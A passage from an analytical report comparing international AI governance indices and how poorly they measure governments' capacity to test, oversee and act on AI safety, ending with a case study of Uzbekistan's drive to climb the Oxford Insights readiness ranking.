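| Non-state initiatives | Work by companies, universities, unions, media and others | An AI ethics and governance office at the technology company Fujitsu |

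The plant guidelines are the most substantial of these examples because they contain a method for checking whether an AI system is reliable. But the method is for plant owners and their suppliers, so it doesn't show that anyone in the Japanese government could do the checking. Among the government actions in the guide, only a body that checks compliance comes close to a working capability, while a working group may never produce anything.

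Adams and colleagues also highlight two countries for their work on safety. The United Arab Emirates published principles that encourage organisations to look for weaknesses in their AI systems and document their tests. Ireland published a standards roadmap, which noted that a robust system for checking AI would need timely guidance for industry. Both documents describe testing that others should do or that a future system will require.

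Singapore's plan for a foundation to develop open-source AI testing tools is closer to evaluation capacity than either index is. Adams and colleagues present the plan as an example of international cooperation.

Even with such a broad definition, Adams and colleagues found that only 38 countries had taken steps on safety, accuracy and reliability, and only 34 had a government framework. About 50 countries, or 36%, had at least one of the two. If the 38 are the countries with government actions, then about 22 had both, and about 12 had a framework but no actions.

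### The second edition

The Global Center released the second edition on July 8, 2026, Financial Nigeria reports. It covers November 2023 to September 2025. The Center regrouped its indicators into five dimensions, including "Trust and Safety". It also changed the pillars to AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions.

The most useful change for measuring capacity is a sharper distinction between having a framework and implementing it. Researchers looked for evidence of implementation, such as institutions, budgets, monitoring systems or consultations, and found some in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active. The figure was 45% in the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

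Governments have meanwhile addressed many more topics, as the EU-Africa Chamber's text of the announcement shows:

| | Global South | Global North |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of topics covered, first edition | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Average number of topics covered, second edition | 4.7 | 11.1 |
| Share of framework cases that are non-binding | 78% | 42% |
| Average score out of 100 | 27 | 55 |

The gap in coverage between the North and the South widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4, although coverage grew faster in the South (88%) than in the North (35%). The difference in binding rules is proportionally larger. If the binding shares apply evenly across topics, an average country in the South has binding rules on about one topic (22% of 4.7), and an average country in the North has them on more than six (58% of 11.1).

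The Center reports that AI safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of governance, but it criticizes governments for treating safety as a technical problem and neglecting harm to people. For example, only 49 countries have frameworks on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence.

This is a fair criticism of a government that checks whether a chatbot is reliable but ignores its use for harassment. But it does not show that governments have enough technical capacity, because the growth the Center describes may consist largely of documents.

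The ranking is a further reason to doubt that the index measures safety capacity. Norway leads with 74.66, followed by Italy and Ireland. The Kyrgyz Republic scores 51.64, less than two points behind the United States. It ranks above South Korea (47.69) and Singapore (45.21), even though both have state-backed institutes that test AI. Kenya, a member of the network of safety institutes, ranks below Nigeria and Egypt.

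Eleven of the top fifteen countries are in the European Union and subject to its AI Act. The Act gives Latvia, ranked ninth, the same rules as Germany, ranked sixth, but Latvia has fewer people to enforce them. The ranking would therefore be a poor guide to which governments can examine a new model, though it may still be accurate about rights.

### Twelve questions about democratic values

The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* is a simpler index. It began with 30 countries and reached 90 in its sixth edition, published in 2026. Researchers write a report on each country and answer 12 questions about it with yes, partly or no, according to its website. The results place countries in five tiers.

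CAIDP's founder, Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, lists the questions. They fall into four kinds:

| Kind of question | What CAIDP asks about |
|---|---|
| Endorsement | The OECD's AI principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, international guidance on AI and privacy |
| Implementation | The OECD's principles, the Universal Declaration, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |
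| Openness of policymaking | Public participation, access to policy documents |
| Oversight and transparency | An independent AI agency, transparency of algorithms |

That makes 11, because Rotenberg's list includes public participation twice, apparently by mistake. Four of the questions are only about whether a government has endorsed something. If every question counts equally, a country could earn a third of the points with endorsements alone.

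The questions about implementation are less demanding than they sound. Since the 2023 edition, the Center for AI and Digital Policy has based its answer about the Universal Declaration on Freedom House's classification of countries as free, partly free or not free, which is not about AI. In the same edition, the Center gave Canada, France, Japan and South Korea top marks for implementing the OECD principles, and described the four countries as central to developing and implementing the first global framework for AI policy. Helping to write the principles does not show that a country follows them at home.

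One of the ten OECD principles concerns robustness, security and safety, so a strict answer to the implementation question would have to take safety into account. But that question is one of 12, so if all questions and principles had equal weight, this principle would account for about 0.8% of the total score.

The AI and Democratic Values Index has no question about whether anyone in the country can test an AI system. Rotenberg nevertheless names the safety institute as one of Britain's strengths, and lists the end of AI safety research programmes at federal agencies among the reasons America fell to the third tier. CAIDP evidently thinks both matter. Yet Britain's answers on treaties, public participation and privacy could stay the same if it closed the institute. Its answer on having an independent agency wouldn't necessarily change either, because the institute is part of a government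 department.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) also recommends a "termination obligation", a duty to shut down AI systems that people can no longer control. This duty is very close to authority to act, and the Center could fairly easily turn it into a yes-or-no question by asking whether the law requires such a shutdown and whether an official can order one.

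Canada shows that a high rank does not necessarily mean strong legal powers over AI. It is in the top tier for 2026, and Rotenberg counts its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among its strengths. Elsewhere in the same presentation, he notes that the bill failed to pass and attributes Canada's rank to existing strengths such as its privacy law. Canada does have those strengths, but its officials cannot use an unpassed bill to stop an AI system.

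### From a commitment to a test

When the second Global Index appeared, its founder, Rachel Adams, distinguished between "responsible AI as a commitment and responsible AI as a capability". Pam Dixon, a contributor to CAIDP's index, makes a similar point in the World Privacy Forum's *WPF commends CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index*, where she calls for comparing strategies "on the books" with what happens "on the ground". The makers of both indices therefore know that a country's commitments may not match its capability or practice.

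Suppose a government publishes a guideline that dangerous AI models should be tested before release. It still has to assign the testing to an organisation, build evaluation capacity and make sure someone acts on the results.

The Global Index's new data on implementation provide some evidence of whether a framework has led to a working capability. But a researcher could count a guideline as implemented even if the government's only further step was to hold a consultation about it. The 55% figure therefore probably overstates the share of frameworks that have led to a working capability.

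An index based mainly on frameworks could also underrate a state that builds safety capability before it passes an AI law, or reflect that capability late. Britain, for example, founded its safety institute without first passing such a law.

Commitments are still some evidence of safety capacity, and a lack of them is stronger evidence that a country has little. A government with no guideline, working group or other activity on AI safety is very unlikely to have a team that can test an advanced model. In the first Global Index, about 88 of the 138 countries had no such activity. The index did not show whether the other 50 had testers or only documents.

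### The four-part audit of both

The Global Index is the only index covered so far with some evidence on all four parts, but it measures none of them directly. Its evidence on evaluation capacity consists of guidelines and bodies that check compliance.

The first edition's theme on access to remedy and redress provides the closest evidence on incident response. Adams and colleagues found frameworks for it in 35 countries, but most had no clear procedures for investigating complaints or correcting errors. A complaints procedure can reveal a failure, but a right to compensation does not contain a system that is still causing harm.

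Safety research can earn credit under non-state initiatives because the guide to the safety theme includes academic institutions. A company's ethics office also counts, so the score can rise without any research. The Global Center has a better proxy for authority to act than Oxford Insights does, because it distinguishes binding from non-binding frameworks. However, a binding rule may only require a company to publish information.

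CAIDP's question about whether a country has an independent agency is a weak proxy for authority to act, because an agency may have the power to investigate a system but not to withdraw it. The answers to the other questions would probably stay the same if a country gained or lost testers, incident teams or safety researchers.

| Part of safety capacity | Global Index on Responsible AI | AI and Democratic Values Index |
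|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Weak proxy: guidelines and compliance bodies | Absent |
| Incident response | Weak proxy: access to redress, in the first edition | Absent |
| Safety research | Weak proxy: initiatives by universities and companies | Absent |
| Authority to act | Proxy: binding frameworks | Weak proxy: independent AI agency |

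## The Global Index for AI Safety from Beijing

*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from a group of research institutes in Beijing, scores 40 countries on how ready they are to deal with dangers from AI. The whole ranking is about safety, which was one of 19 themes in the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI. It has six pillars, divided into 12 dimensions. Of the country rankings covered so far, this one comes closest in its aim to measuring safety capacity.

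### From the AGILE Index to a safety index

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, leads the team behind the index. A Chinese national science programme and Beijing's science commission funded the work. China is one of the ranked countries, but it came third, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

The team built the safety index on its broader AGILE Index. The first edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), covered 14 countries with four pillars: AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. Its guiding principle is that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development, but the team averages the pillars, which does not reward a match. A country with 90 for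 development and 30 for instruments gets as much from those two pillars as a country with 60 for both.

The safety index drops the development pillar, so supercomputers and private investment no longer count toward a country's score. This change alone makes it more relevant to safety than the index it is based on.

The safety index came out on February 7, 2025, and appears to have had no second edition. The second edition of its parent index, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), appeared in July 2025 with 40 countries and 43 indicators, including a new one for papers on AI safety and security. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) presented it to business readers that October.

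In the 2025 AGILE Index, China overtook the United States. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to looser American policy, including the repeal of an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, which they say lowered the American score for legislation. Yet in their scoring rules, they give the United States as an example of a country that earns the full 100 points for comprehensive AI law.

The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026) comes from a different team, based at Fudan University, though it could be mistaken for a new edition of the Global Index for AI Safety. It ranks the United States first and China second, according to the center's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

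### Twelve countries and a gap

In the safety index, the Netherlands, in 12th place, scores 12.3 points higher than Argentina, in 13th. That gap is slightly larger than the 12.1 points between Argentina and Peru, which is in last place.

The team's own lists largely explain the pattern. For each country, the team searched public information for a national safety institution, a law related to AI safety, and a technical or policy framework:

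| Rank | Country | Score | Institution | Law | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 76.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Britain | 74.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | China | 72.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | South Korea | 70.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Japan | 66.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Singapore | 65.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Canada | 60.1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 | France | 54.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
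| 9 | Germany | 49.4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Australia | 49.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | Saudi Arabia | 43.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | Netherlands | 40.2 | No | No | Yes |
| 13 | Argentina | 27.9 | Yes | No | No |
| 14 | Italy | 27.7 | No | No | No |
| 15 | India | 27.5 | No | No | No |
| 40 | Peru | 15.8 | No | No | No |

The top six countries have all three items, the next five have two, and the rest have at most one. The Netherlands stands out among the countries with one item, partly because it took part in more international activities. The table is based on the index's appendix. The main text lists New Zealand instead of Singapore among the countries with both a law and a framework, probably by mistake, since New Zealand ranks only 21st.

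Zeng and colleagues do not state the weight of each pillar in the safety index. If they average the pillars, as they do in the AGILE Index, each accounts for a sixth of the total, or 16.7 points. The American score fits this assumption. Full marks on four pillars, 50 on the pillar that includes incidents and 5 on existential safety would give (4 × 100 + 50 + 5) ÷ 6 = 75.8, close to the published score of 76.0. The calculations below use equal weights, though this check is rough.

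The pillars draw on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Pillar | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity, AI incidents | A United Nations agency's cybersecurity index, the OECD's incident monitor |
| National institutions | Safety institutes, networks, laboratories | Search of public information |
| Governance instruments | Laws, technical and policy frameworks | Search of public information |
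| Research | Safety papers, safety patents | Databases of papers and patents |
| International participation | Governments, companies, academics and civil society | Lists of participants in ten activities |
| Existential safety | Government strategies, company strategies | Government plans, grades from the Future of Life Institute |

### A police unit counted as a safety institution

Zeng and colleagues list safety institutions in nine countries, including Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security. The July 2024 ministerial resolution that created it, the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024), describes a police unit whose mission is to use AI to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime. Its tasks include patrolling social media, searching live camera footage for wanted people, predicting crimes from past data and flying surveillance drones.

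The head of the ministry's cybercrime directorate runs the unit, and the federal police and security forces supply its members. The resolution provides no new money, and none of the 11 tasks involves testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour. The unit looks for cyberattacks and uses AI as a security tool, but its work does not include protecting people from AI.

The error probably arose because Spanish has one word, *seguridad*, for both safety and security, as does Chinese. Human rights groups saw the unit as a possible danger. In CELS's *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública* (2024), seven organisations, including the Argentine branch of Amnesty International, formally asked the security minister for information about it.

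The mistake probably raised Argentina's rank. Denmark and Peru have no listed institution, law or framework, and the team found no international participation by either. Denmark scores 19.1 and Peru 15.8. Argentina has the same record apart from the police unit and scores 27.9. The three countries also differ in incidents, cybersecurity and research, but the unit probably accounts for much of the gap in scores. Without the unit, Argentina would probably rank near the bottom.

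Most of the other institutions on the list are real safety bodies, but they were at very different stages. When the index came out, Britain's institute had existed for 15 months and South Korea's for about ten weeks. France was included because of an agreement between two research bodies that aimed to set up an evaluation centre. The method description includes no adjustment for staff, budget, computing power or access to unreleased models.

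A new institution could raise a country's score even if the country had tested no models. If India founded one and received full marks for it, its score would rise from 27.5 to about 44.2, enough for 11th place.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a finer scale, which helps only a little. It awards 10 points for a founding safety institute, 8 for an established body, 5 for one a government has announced and 2 for one it has proposed. This distinguishes working bodies from those only announced or proposed but still ignores staff numbers.

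### Laws on cyberattacks count, but the EU's AI Act does not

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the laws in their list concern cybersecurity and information security. The American entry is a 2015 bill on sharing information about cyberattacks. China's is its Cybersecurity Law, and Britain's is the Online Safety Act, which mainly regulates harmful content on websites. Some entries, including those for Canada and South Africa, are bills. These entries do not show that an official could order a company to withdraw a dangerous AI model.

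The list omits the European Union's AI Act, which had been in force for six months, though most of it did not yet apply. The Act lets national authorities order dangerous AI systems off the market and gives the European Commission the equivalent power over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Of the 13 EU members in the index, it credits only Germany with a law, and that law concerns information technology security. The same team did count the Act when it scored these countries for the AGILE Index five months later.

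If every other EU member received full marks for law because of the Act, each would gain 8.3 points. Italy would rise from 27.7 to 36.0, and the gap after 12th place would shrink from 12.3 points to 7.9. Part of that gap therefore comes from one decision about what to list.

This omission also makes Denmark's rank of 37th out of 40 in this index look less surprising, even though Denmark had the highest score of any country on Oxford Insights' Resilience pillar. The two indices measure different things at different times, and neither result is strong evidence about whether Denmark can test an AI system.

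The list of frameworks is more useful because some entries are methods for testing AI. Britain's entry is Inspect, software that its safety institute wrote for evaluating models. Singapore's is AI Verify, a testing toolkit, and Japan's is a guide to evaluating AI safety. But the list also includes a self-assessment guide from the French privacy regulator and a form Dutch officials can use to assess an AI project's impact. Saudi Arabia's entry, SaifCheck, appears to be a private company's service. A country can therefore get credit for a framework without having a method suited to testing advanced models.

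### Recorded incidents lower the score

The governance environment pillar measures the problems a country faces as well as its preparations. Its incident data come from the OECD's monitor, and more incidents lower the score. The AGILE Index, whose method the safety index follows here, subtracts the incident score from 100. A country can therefore lose points because its newspapers expose failures.

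The United States probably loses the most points for incidents. It accounted for 27% of recorded incidents in 2024, according to Zeng and colleagues. If it scores zero for incidents, it loses 8.3 points, which is more than the gap between it and fourth-placed South Korea.

The method of normalisation extends the penalty to countries with far fewer incidents. Instead of the min-max formula, the team starts with this one:

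score = 25 × (country's value − average) ÷ standard deviation + 50

The Global Index for AI Safety limits scores to between 0 and 100. A country one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the countries differ) above the average gets 75. When a few countries have enormous values, the others' scores end up close together. To spread out the lower scores, the team sets the highest countries aside, applies the formula again to the rest, and repeats the process.

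Zeng and colleagues illustrate the result with each country's number of important machine-learning systems:

| Country | Systems | Min-max score | Score by the team's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 255 | 100 | 100 |
| China | 44 | 17 | 65 |
| Germany | 17 | 7 | 49 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 15 |

If these were incidents instead, Germany would have one-fifteenth as many as the United States. Once its score was subtracted from 100, it would have 93 points under min-max but only 51 under the team's method. The method does distinguish better among countries with low values. It also reduces the leader's advantage on indicators where more is better, which may be one reason the leading countries are closer together in this index than in Stanford's ranking.

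The safety index also appears to overstate the share of incidents that concern safety, which Zeng and colleagues put at about 74% for 2019 to 2024. Their chart shows 7,038 incidents under robustness and digital security and 2,965 under safety, together 74% of all 13,469 incidents. But the OECD can assign one incident to several principles. The counts for the ten principles total about 42,000, or roughly three principles per incident, so many incidents probably appear under both headings. If all the safety incidents also concerned robustness, the share would be 52%.

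The pillar's cybersecurity half comes from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Countries score higher on the agency's index if they have arrangements such as teams that respond to cyberattacks.

### Research sorted by keywords and a language model

The research pillar is the index's strongest contribution because, unlike Stanford and the OECD, Zeng and colleagues count safety papers separately. They searched DBLP, a large database of computer science publications, with keywords from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments. They used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to decide which papers were relevant.

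| Country | Safety papers | Share of all safety papers from the 40 countries |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9,521 | 28.8% |
| United States | 9,319 | 28.1% |
| Germany | 1,816 | 5.5% |
| Britain | 1,772 | 5.4% |
| Australia | 1,249 | 3.8% |
| Canada | 1,055 | 3.2% |
| Singapore | 745 | 2.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 217 | 0.7% |

China and the United States produced more than half of the papers, but smaller countries lead in the share of their AI papers that are about safety, with 9.1% in Singapore, 8.3% in Saudi Arabia and 7.7% in the United Arab Emirates. These percentages measure how much attention a country's researchers give to safety, not whether the country has enough researchers working on it. Saudi Arabia's 8.3% amounts to 217 papers, less than one-fortieth of the number from the United States.

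China leads the United States by only 202 papers, so removing about 2% of China's papers as irrelevant would reverse the order. Zeng and colleagues do not report checking a sample by hand to see how often papers were sorted incorrectly.

The AGILE Index shows how much the method of selecting papers can affect the results. In the 2024 edition, about 3% to 4% of AI papers dealt with governance, while the 2025 edition gives 10.4% for 2020 and 14.4% for 2025. The 2024 edition used a language model to remove irrelevant papers after a keyword search. The 2025 edition describes a search of titles for keywords such as "privacy" and "transparency". Since the new figure is much higher even for 2020, the change of method must explain most of the difference.

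The choice of publications also matters. In Stanford's count of responsible-AI papers at six conferences, the United States was well ahead of China in 2024. The two counts cover different topics and periods, but DBLP also includes many less selective journals and conferences, and the index gives a paper in one of these the same weight as one at a leading conference.

The team defines safety broadly. It sorts the papers into 13 topics, including alignment, reliability and the control of AI agents, which all fit this report's definition of safety research, but also privacy, bias and policy. Privacy was among the main topics, along with alignment, so a country could gain many points from work on protecting personal data. The team has already sorted the papers, so it could fix this by publishing each country's count for each topic.

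Patents are weaker evidence. The team searches for them using the terms "AI safety" and "AI security", and the second term could match a camera system that uses AI to spot burglars. That would repeat the confusion over Argentina's police unit.

### Signatures, attendance and company grades

The index measures international participation by whether a country took part in ten activities, mostly summits, declarations and expert meetings from 2023 and 2024. The United States took part in all ten, Britain and Canada in nine and China in seven. Two of the five government activities concern military AI. Another is the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, so a country with an institute can earn points for it both here and under institutions.

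Some of the credit has little to do with governments. Russia, Hungary and Poland are each credited with one activity, the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which individual scientists and executives signed. Signatures and meeting attendance also stay on the record even if a government later closes its safety institute.

The existential safety pillar measures whether governments and companies have plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Government strategy accounts for 60% of the pillar, and Zeng and colleagues found no such strategy in any of the 40 countries. They do not explain what a strategy must contain, so others cannot easily check this finding. But scoring an absent strategy as zero is more informative than Stanford's practice of filling gaps with a median.

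The remaining 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute gave to companies in 2024. Four of them count for the United States: Anthropic's D+, OpenAI's D−, and the Fs given to Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind's D counts for Britain, and Zhipu AI's F for China. The other 37 countries had no graded company. The pillar therefore hardly distinguishes between countries, although it may make up a sixth of the index.

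Most of Britain's lead over China could come from the grade of one company, which is owned by the American firm Google. If a D is worth 25 out of 100, Britain gets 0.4 × 25 = 10 for the pillar, which adds 1.7 points to its total. Its lead over China is 1.9 points. The grade doesn't measure what British officials can do. The Global Index for AI Safety also treats the company's nationality inconsistently, since it gives Britain no credit under international participation for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed.

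Newer grades would not change the pillar much. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded no company above C− for existential safety and most at D or lower. It also lists Zeng among its reviewers, so a new edition of the Global Index using those grades would be less independent of its source.

### A comparison with Stanford's ranking

A separate safety index would add little if the countries that lead in AI also led in safety. One way to check is to compare the top ten countries in Stanford's ranking for 2023, from Fattorini and colleagues, with their order in the safety index.

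| Country | Stanford rank | Safety index rank of 40 | Order among these ten | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Britain | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| India | 4 | 15 | 9 | 25 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| France | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| South Korea | 7 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Germany | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Japan | 9 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Singapore | 10 | 6 | 6 | 16 |

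Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement in one number. It is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and around 0 when they are unrelated. For ten countries, with squared differences that add up to 94, the formula gives:

1 − (6 × 94) ÷ (10 × (10² − 1)) = 0.43

The two rankings agree moderately. The same three countries lead both, but in the Beijing index India and the United Arab Emirates fall far behind countries that Stanford ranks below them. The Beijing team lists no institution, law or framework for either country.

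The correlation depends heavily on which countries are included. Without India and the United Arab Emirates, it is 0.71 among the remaining eight. If the United States, China and Britain are removed instead, it is −0.64, so among the other seven, countries that do better in one ranking tend to do worse in the other. A result that changes this much when two or three countries are removed can't support a general claim. With ten countries, a correlation would need to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

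The ten selected countries are all near the top of Stanford's ranking, where scores are close together. Comparing every country in both indices would probably show stronger agreement, because it would include countries with little AI research and no safety institution, which do badly in both.

The correlation also depends on the edition of Stanford's ranking. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China* reports that the 2025 edition puts Britain sixth and India seventh for 2023.

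Even a firm correlation would only describe how two sets of indicators relate. A country could fall in the safety index because it lacks testers or because the team overlooked its laws, and the correlation would not show which.

### The four-part audit

Like the Global Index on Responsible AI, the safety index has evidence on all four parts, but it gives them much more weight. It is also the first index in this audit to measure one part, research, directly. It does so by counting safety papers, although the count also includes work on privacy, bias and policy.

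The score for institutions and testing tools is only a proxy for evaluation capacity, because it would probably stay the same if an institute lost its staff or its access to models. The cybersecurity score is a weak proxy for incident response, as it is in WITSA's index. The laws are a weak proxy for authority to act, since they mostly concern other subjects.

The AGILE Index has similar evidence but spreads it among many indicators on other topics. The index covers cybersecurity, safety papers, and whether a country has AI laws or a scheme for certifying AI systems.

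| Part of safety capacity | Global Index for AI Safety | Share of its total, if pillars count equally | AGILE Index 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Proxy: safety institutions and frameworks | 25.0% | Weak proxy: certification schemes |
| Incident response | Weak proxy: cybersecurity | 8.3% | Weak proxy at most: cybersecurity |
| Safety research | Measured directly, mixed with other topics: papers, plus patents as a weak proxy | 16.7% | Measured directly, mixed with security: papers |
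| Authority to act | Weak proxy: mostly cybersecurity laws | 8.3% | Weak proxy: AI laws |

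## National strategies that aim for a place in the rankings

Most AI rankings leave out safety capacity, and this matters because governments act on them. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argued in 2023 that for many states rising in the rankings had become "a matter of policy". Uzbekistan and Vietnam have both written a target rank into their national AI strategies. Uzbekistan aims for the top 50 of Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index by 2030. Vietnam set a goal in 2021 of reaching the world's top 50 by 2030, but did not say which ranking it meant.

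### Three criticisms of the rankings' influence

Chatham House worried that a government that sees AI as a race may skip ethical safeguards when it urgently wants an advantage. It may also adopt safeguards only because they help it get ahead, and could drop them once they don't. Chatham House also considered the rankings poor guides to progress. A figure for public investment in AI doesn't show what the money bought, and more than a dozen of Tortoise's indicators used data from LinkedIn, where people describe their own skills.

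Erkkilä, who found that the new AI rankings reuse data from older competitiveness rankings, explains how a ranking can steer policy without orders. He calls this a policy script, in which an organisation diagnoses a problem and then prescribes measures that supposedly suit any country. For example, it may diagnose a talent shortage from a low score and prescribe attracting more talent. Index makers support their scripts with stories about earlier technological revolutions, which make AI look like another round of a familiar economic contest. A minister who accepts the script has little reason to consider options outside it, such as regulating AI globally.

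Levy Yeyati (2025) argues in *Are we ready for AI?* that governments "invest for the index", publishing glossy strategies, chasing patent counts and setting up showcase institutions because budgets and reputations depend on the scores. He thinks this particularly harms Latin America, where much innovation happens in informal businesses and on mobile phones and never produces a patent.

His examples are less convincing than his argument. He says that the United Arab Emirates hired top talent to rise in innovation rankings, and that perceived gaps in readiness partly motivated the European Union's AI Act. But a country that wants an AI industry has good reason to hire talent even if nobody ranks it. The evidence would be stronger if a government named a ranking in its strategy and then took steps that made little sense except as a way to climb it.

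### Uzbekistan's target

The President of Uzbekistan's *Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies until 2030* (2024) lists a place "among the top 50 countries" in Oxford Insights' index as one of its goals for 2030. An appendix sets targets of 75th place in 2026, 65th in 2028 and 50th in 2030, up from 87th at the time. The president made the minister of digital technologies personally accountable for carrying out the resolution that contains the strategy.

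The action plan for 2024 to 2026 has 21 tasks, one of which is solely to improve the country's position in international AI rankings. Officials were to have international experts analyse the situation by May 2025 and send proposals to the cabinet by September.

Government of Uzbekistan (2025), a booklet explaining the government's thinking, devotes a chapter to the index before discussing the strategy. The chapter reports that the country scored 43.79 in the 2023 edition, slightly below the global average of 44.94, and fell eight places. It attributes this to the technology sector pillar, where it considers 80% of the indicators problematic and in need of urgent action. It then compares Uzbekistan with Kazakhstan, which ranked 15 places higher. In discussing other countries' experience, the booklet prints each country's rank beneath its name.

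This closely resembles what Erkkilä calls a policy script, with the diagnosis taken from the index. The strategy's other 2030 targets cover computing capacity, open data, software sales, AI projects, trained specialists, laboratories and professors, but none concerns safety.

The action plan does include some protective measures. Officials were to draft ethical rules for AI, rules to protect personal data, and new national standards. The president also ordered a new state centre to carry out an "expert evaluation" of AI software. The centre could add to the country's evaluation capacity if its experts test for dangerous behaviour, but they could equally check only whether the software works and is worth its price.

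The centre's other duties may also conflict with strict testing. It shares responsibility for improving Uzbekistan's place in the rankings, and it may earn money by selling shares in startups that it supplies with technical infrastructure. It would then have a financial reason to play down any serious fault it found in those startups' products. The action plan contains no channel for reporting AI incidents and no team to investigate them.

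### How Uzbekistan rose 25 places

Uzbekistan climbed 17 places to 70th in the 2024 edition and another eight to 62nd in the 2025 edition, so it has already passed its target for 2028. The Uzbek president's website presents the first rise as a result of approving the strategy and founding the centre.

That explanation is plausible but unflattering, because Uzbekistan probably earned the points for the document itself. The president signed the strategy in October 2024, too late for it to have changed much in practice by the end of that year. According to the Tashkent Times, the 2024 index singled out Uzbekistan, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and Zambia as countries that had formalised their AI strategies that year.

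Publishing a strategy could have earned a lot of points. Chatham House says that the older version of the index had ten equally weighted indicators, including whether a country had an AI strategy. The Uzbek booklet describes them as ten groups containing 39 indicators. The groups can't all have had exactly equal weights, because the index's three pillars were weighted equally and ten groups can't be split evenly among three pillars. But if having a strategy was worth roughly a tenth of the total, publishing one could add as many as ten points. Only 4.77 points had separated Uzbekistan from Kazakhstan the year before.

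Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, reported the 2025 scores, which show where the country does well. The weights are the ones that reproduce Oxford Insights' published totals.

| Pillar | Share of total score | Uzbekistan's score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | 80.50 |
| Governance | 15% | 79.13 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | 64.42 |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | 45.87 |
| Resilience | 10% | 39.61 |
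| Development and Diffusion | 25% | 38.75 |

Trend gives Uzbekistan's Policy Capacity score as 88.50, but this must be a misprint, because only 80.50 produces the reported total of 54.7. Uzbekistan's two highest scores are for the pillars that depend most on documents. Its score for Resilience, the only pillar that covers risks to safety and security, is almost its lowest. Uzbekistan scores lower on Resilience than Kiribati, where Oxford Insights found essentially no AI policy.

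A government that wanted to rise further might not start with Resilience, because raising that score by 20 points would add two points to the total, the same as raising the AI Infrastructure score by eight. The President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) describes an August 2026 briefing in which officials told the president about the next steps. They had put $24 million of computing equipment into operation and proposed spending another $70 million. They also discussed better data, raising the number of AI projects to more than 100 that year, training courses and AI advisers for local governors. The account restates the top-50 goal but lists no safety measure.

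Uzbekistan's supercomputer was 90% in use within a month, so the country evidently needed it, and it would be wrong to conclude that it was bought for the sake of rank. The strategy also aims to raise sales of AI software and services to $1.5 billion, which is reason enough to invest. The government also seems to make a habit of setting rank targets. It wants the country to be among the top 30 in the United Nations' index of electronic government as well, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *Artificial intelligence and digitalization priorities reviewed* (2026).

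### Advice from the maker of the index

Since 2024 Uzbekistan has worked on its AI policy with Oxford Insights, which makes the index. This step is harder to explain without the ranking. The Government of Uzbekistan's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (2026) credits the cooperation with measurable progress in international rankings. The two sides assessed the country's AI potential, and Uzbekistan received recommendations for using AI in public administration. The cooperation also produced documents on AI in the public sector, ethics, procurement, data exchange and regulation.

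Documents of this kind count towards the Policy Capacity and Governance pillars. Rakhmonova's *AI capacity has increased*, a report for the state news agency, says that the minister and Richard Stirling, the head of Oxford Insights, discussed the next stage, including a possible role for a local office of the company.

Uzbekistan's score is harder to interpret because Oxford Insights both advised the government and scored it. A higher score may mean that the government has improved or that it has learned what the scorers look for. Nothing in either account suggests that Oxford Insights scored Uzbekistan too generously, and its advice may well have been good, since the consultancy has studied 195 governments. The government's announcement does not mention a fee or any separation between the people who advise and the people who score.

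According to both accounts, the partners now want to put the documents into practice, which could make the difference easier to see. If officials start checking the AI systems they buy, for instance, the procurement document will have led to a real capability.

### Vietnam's target without an index

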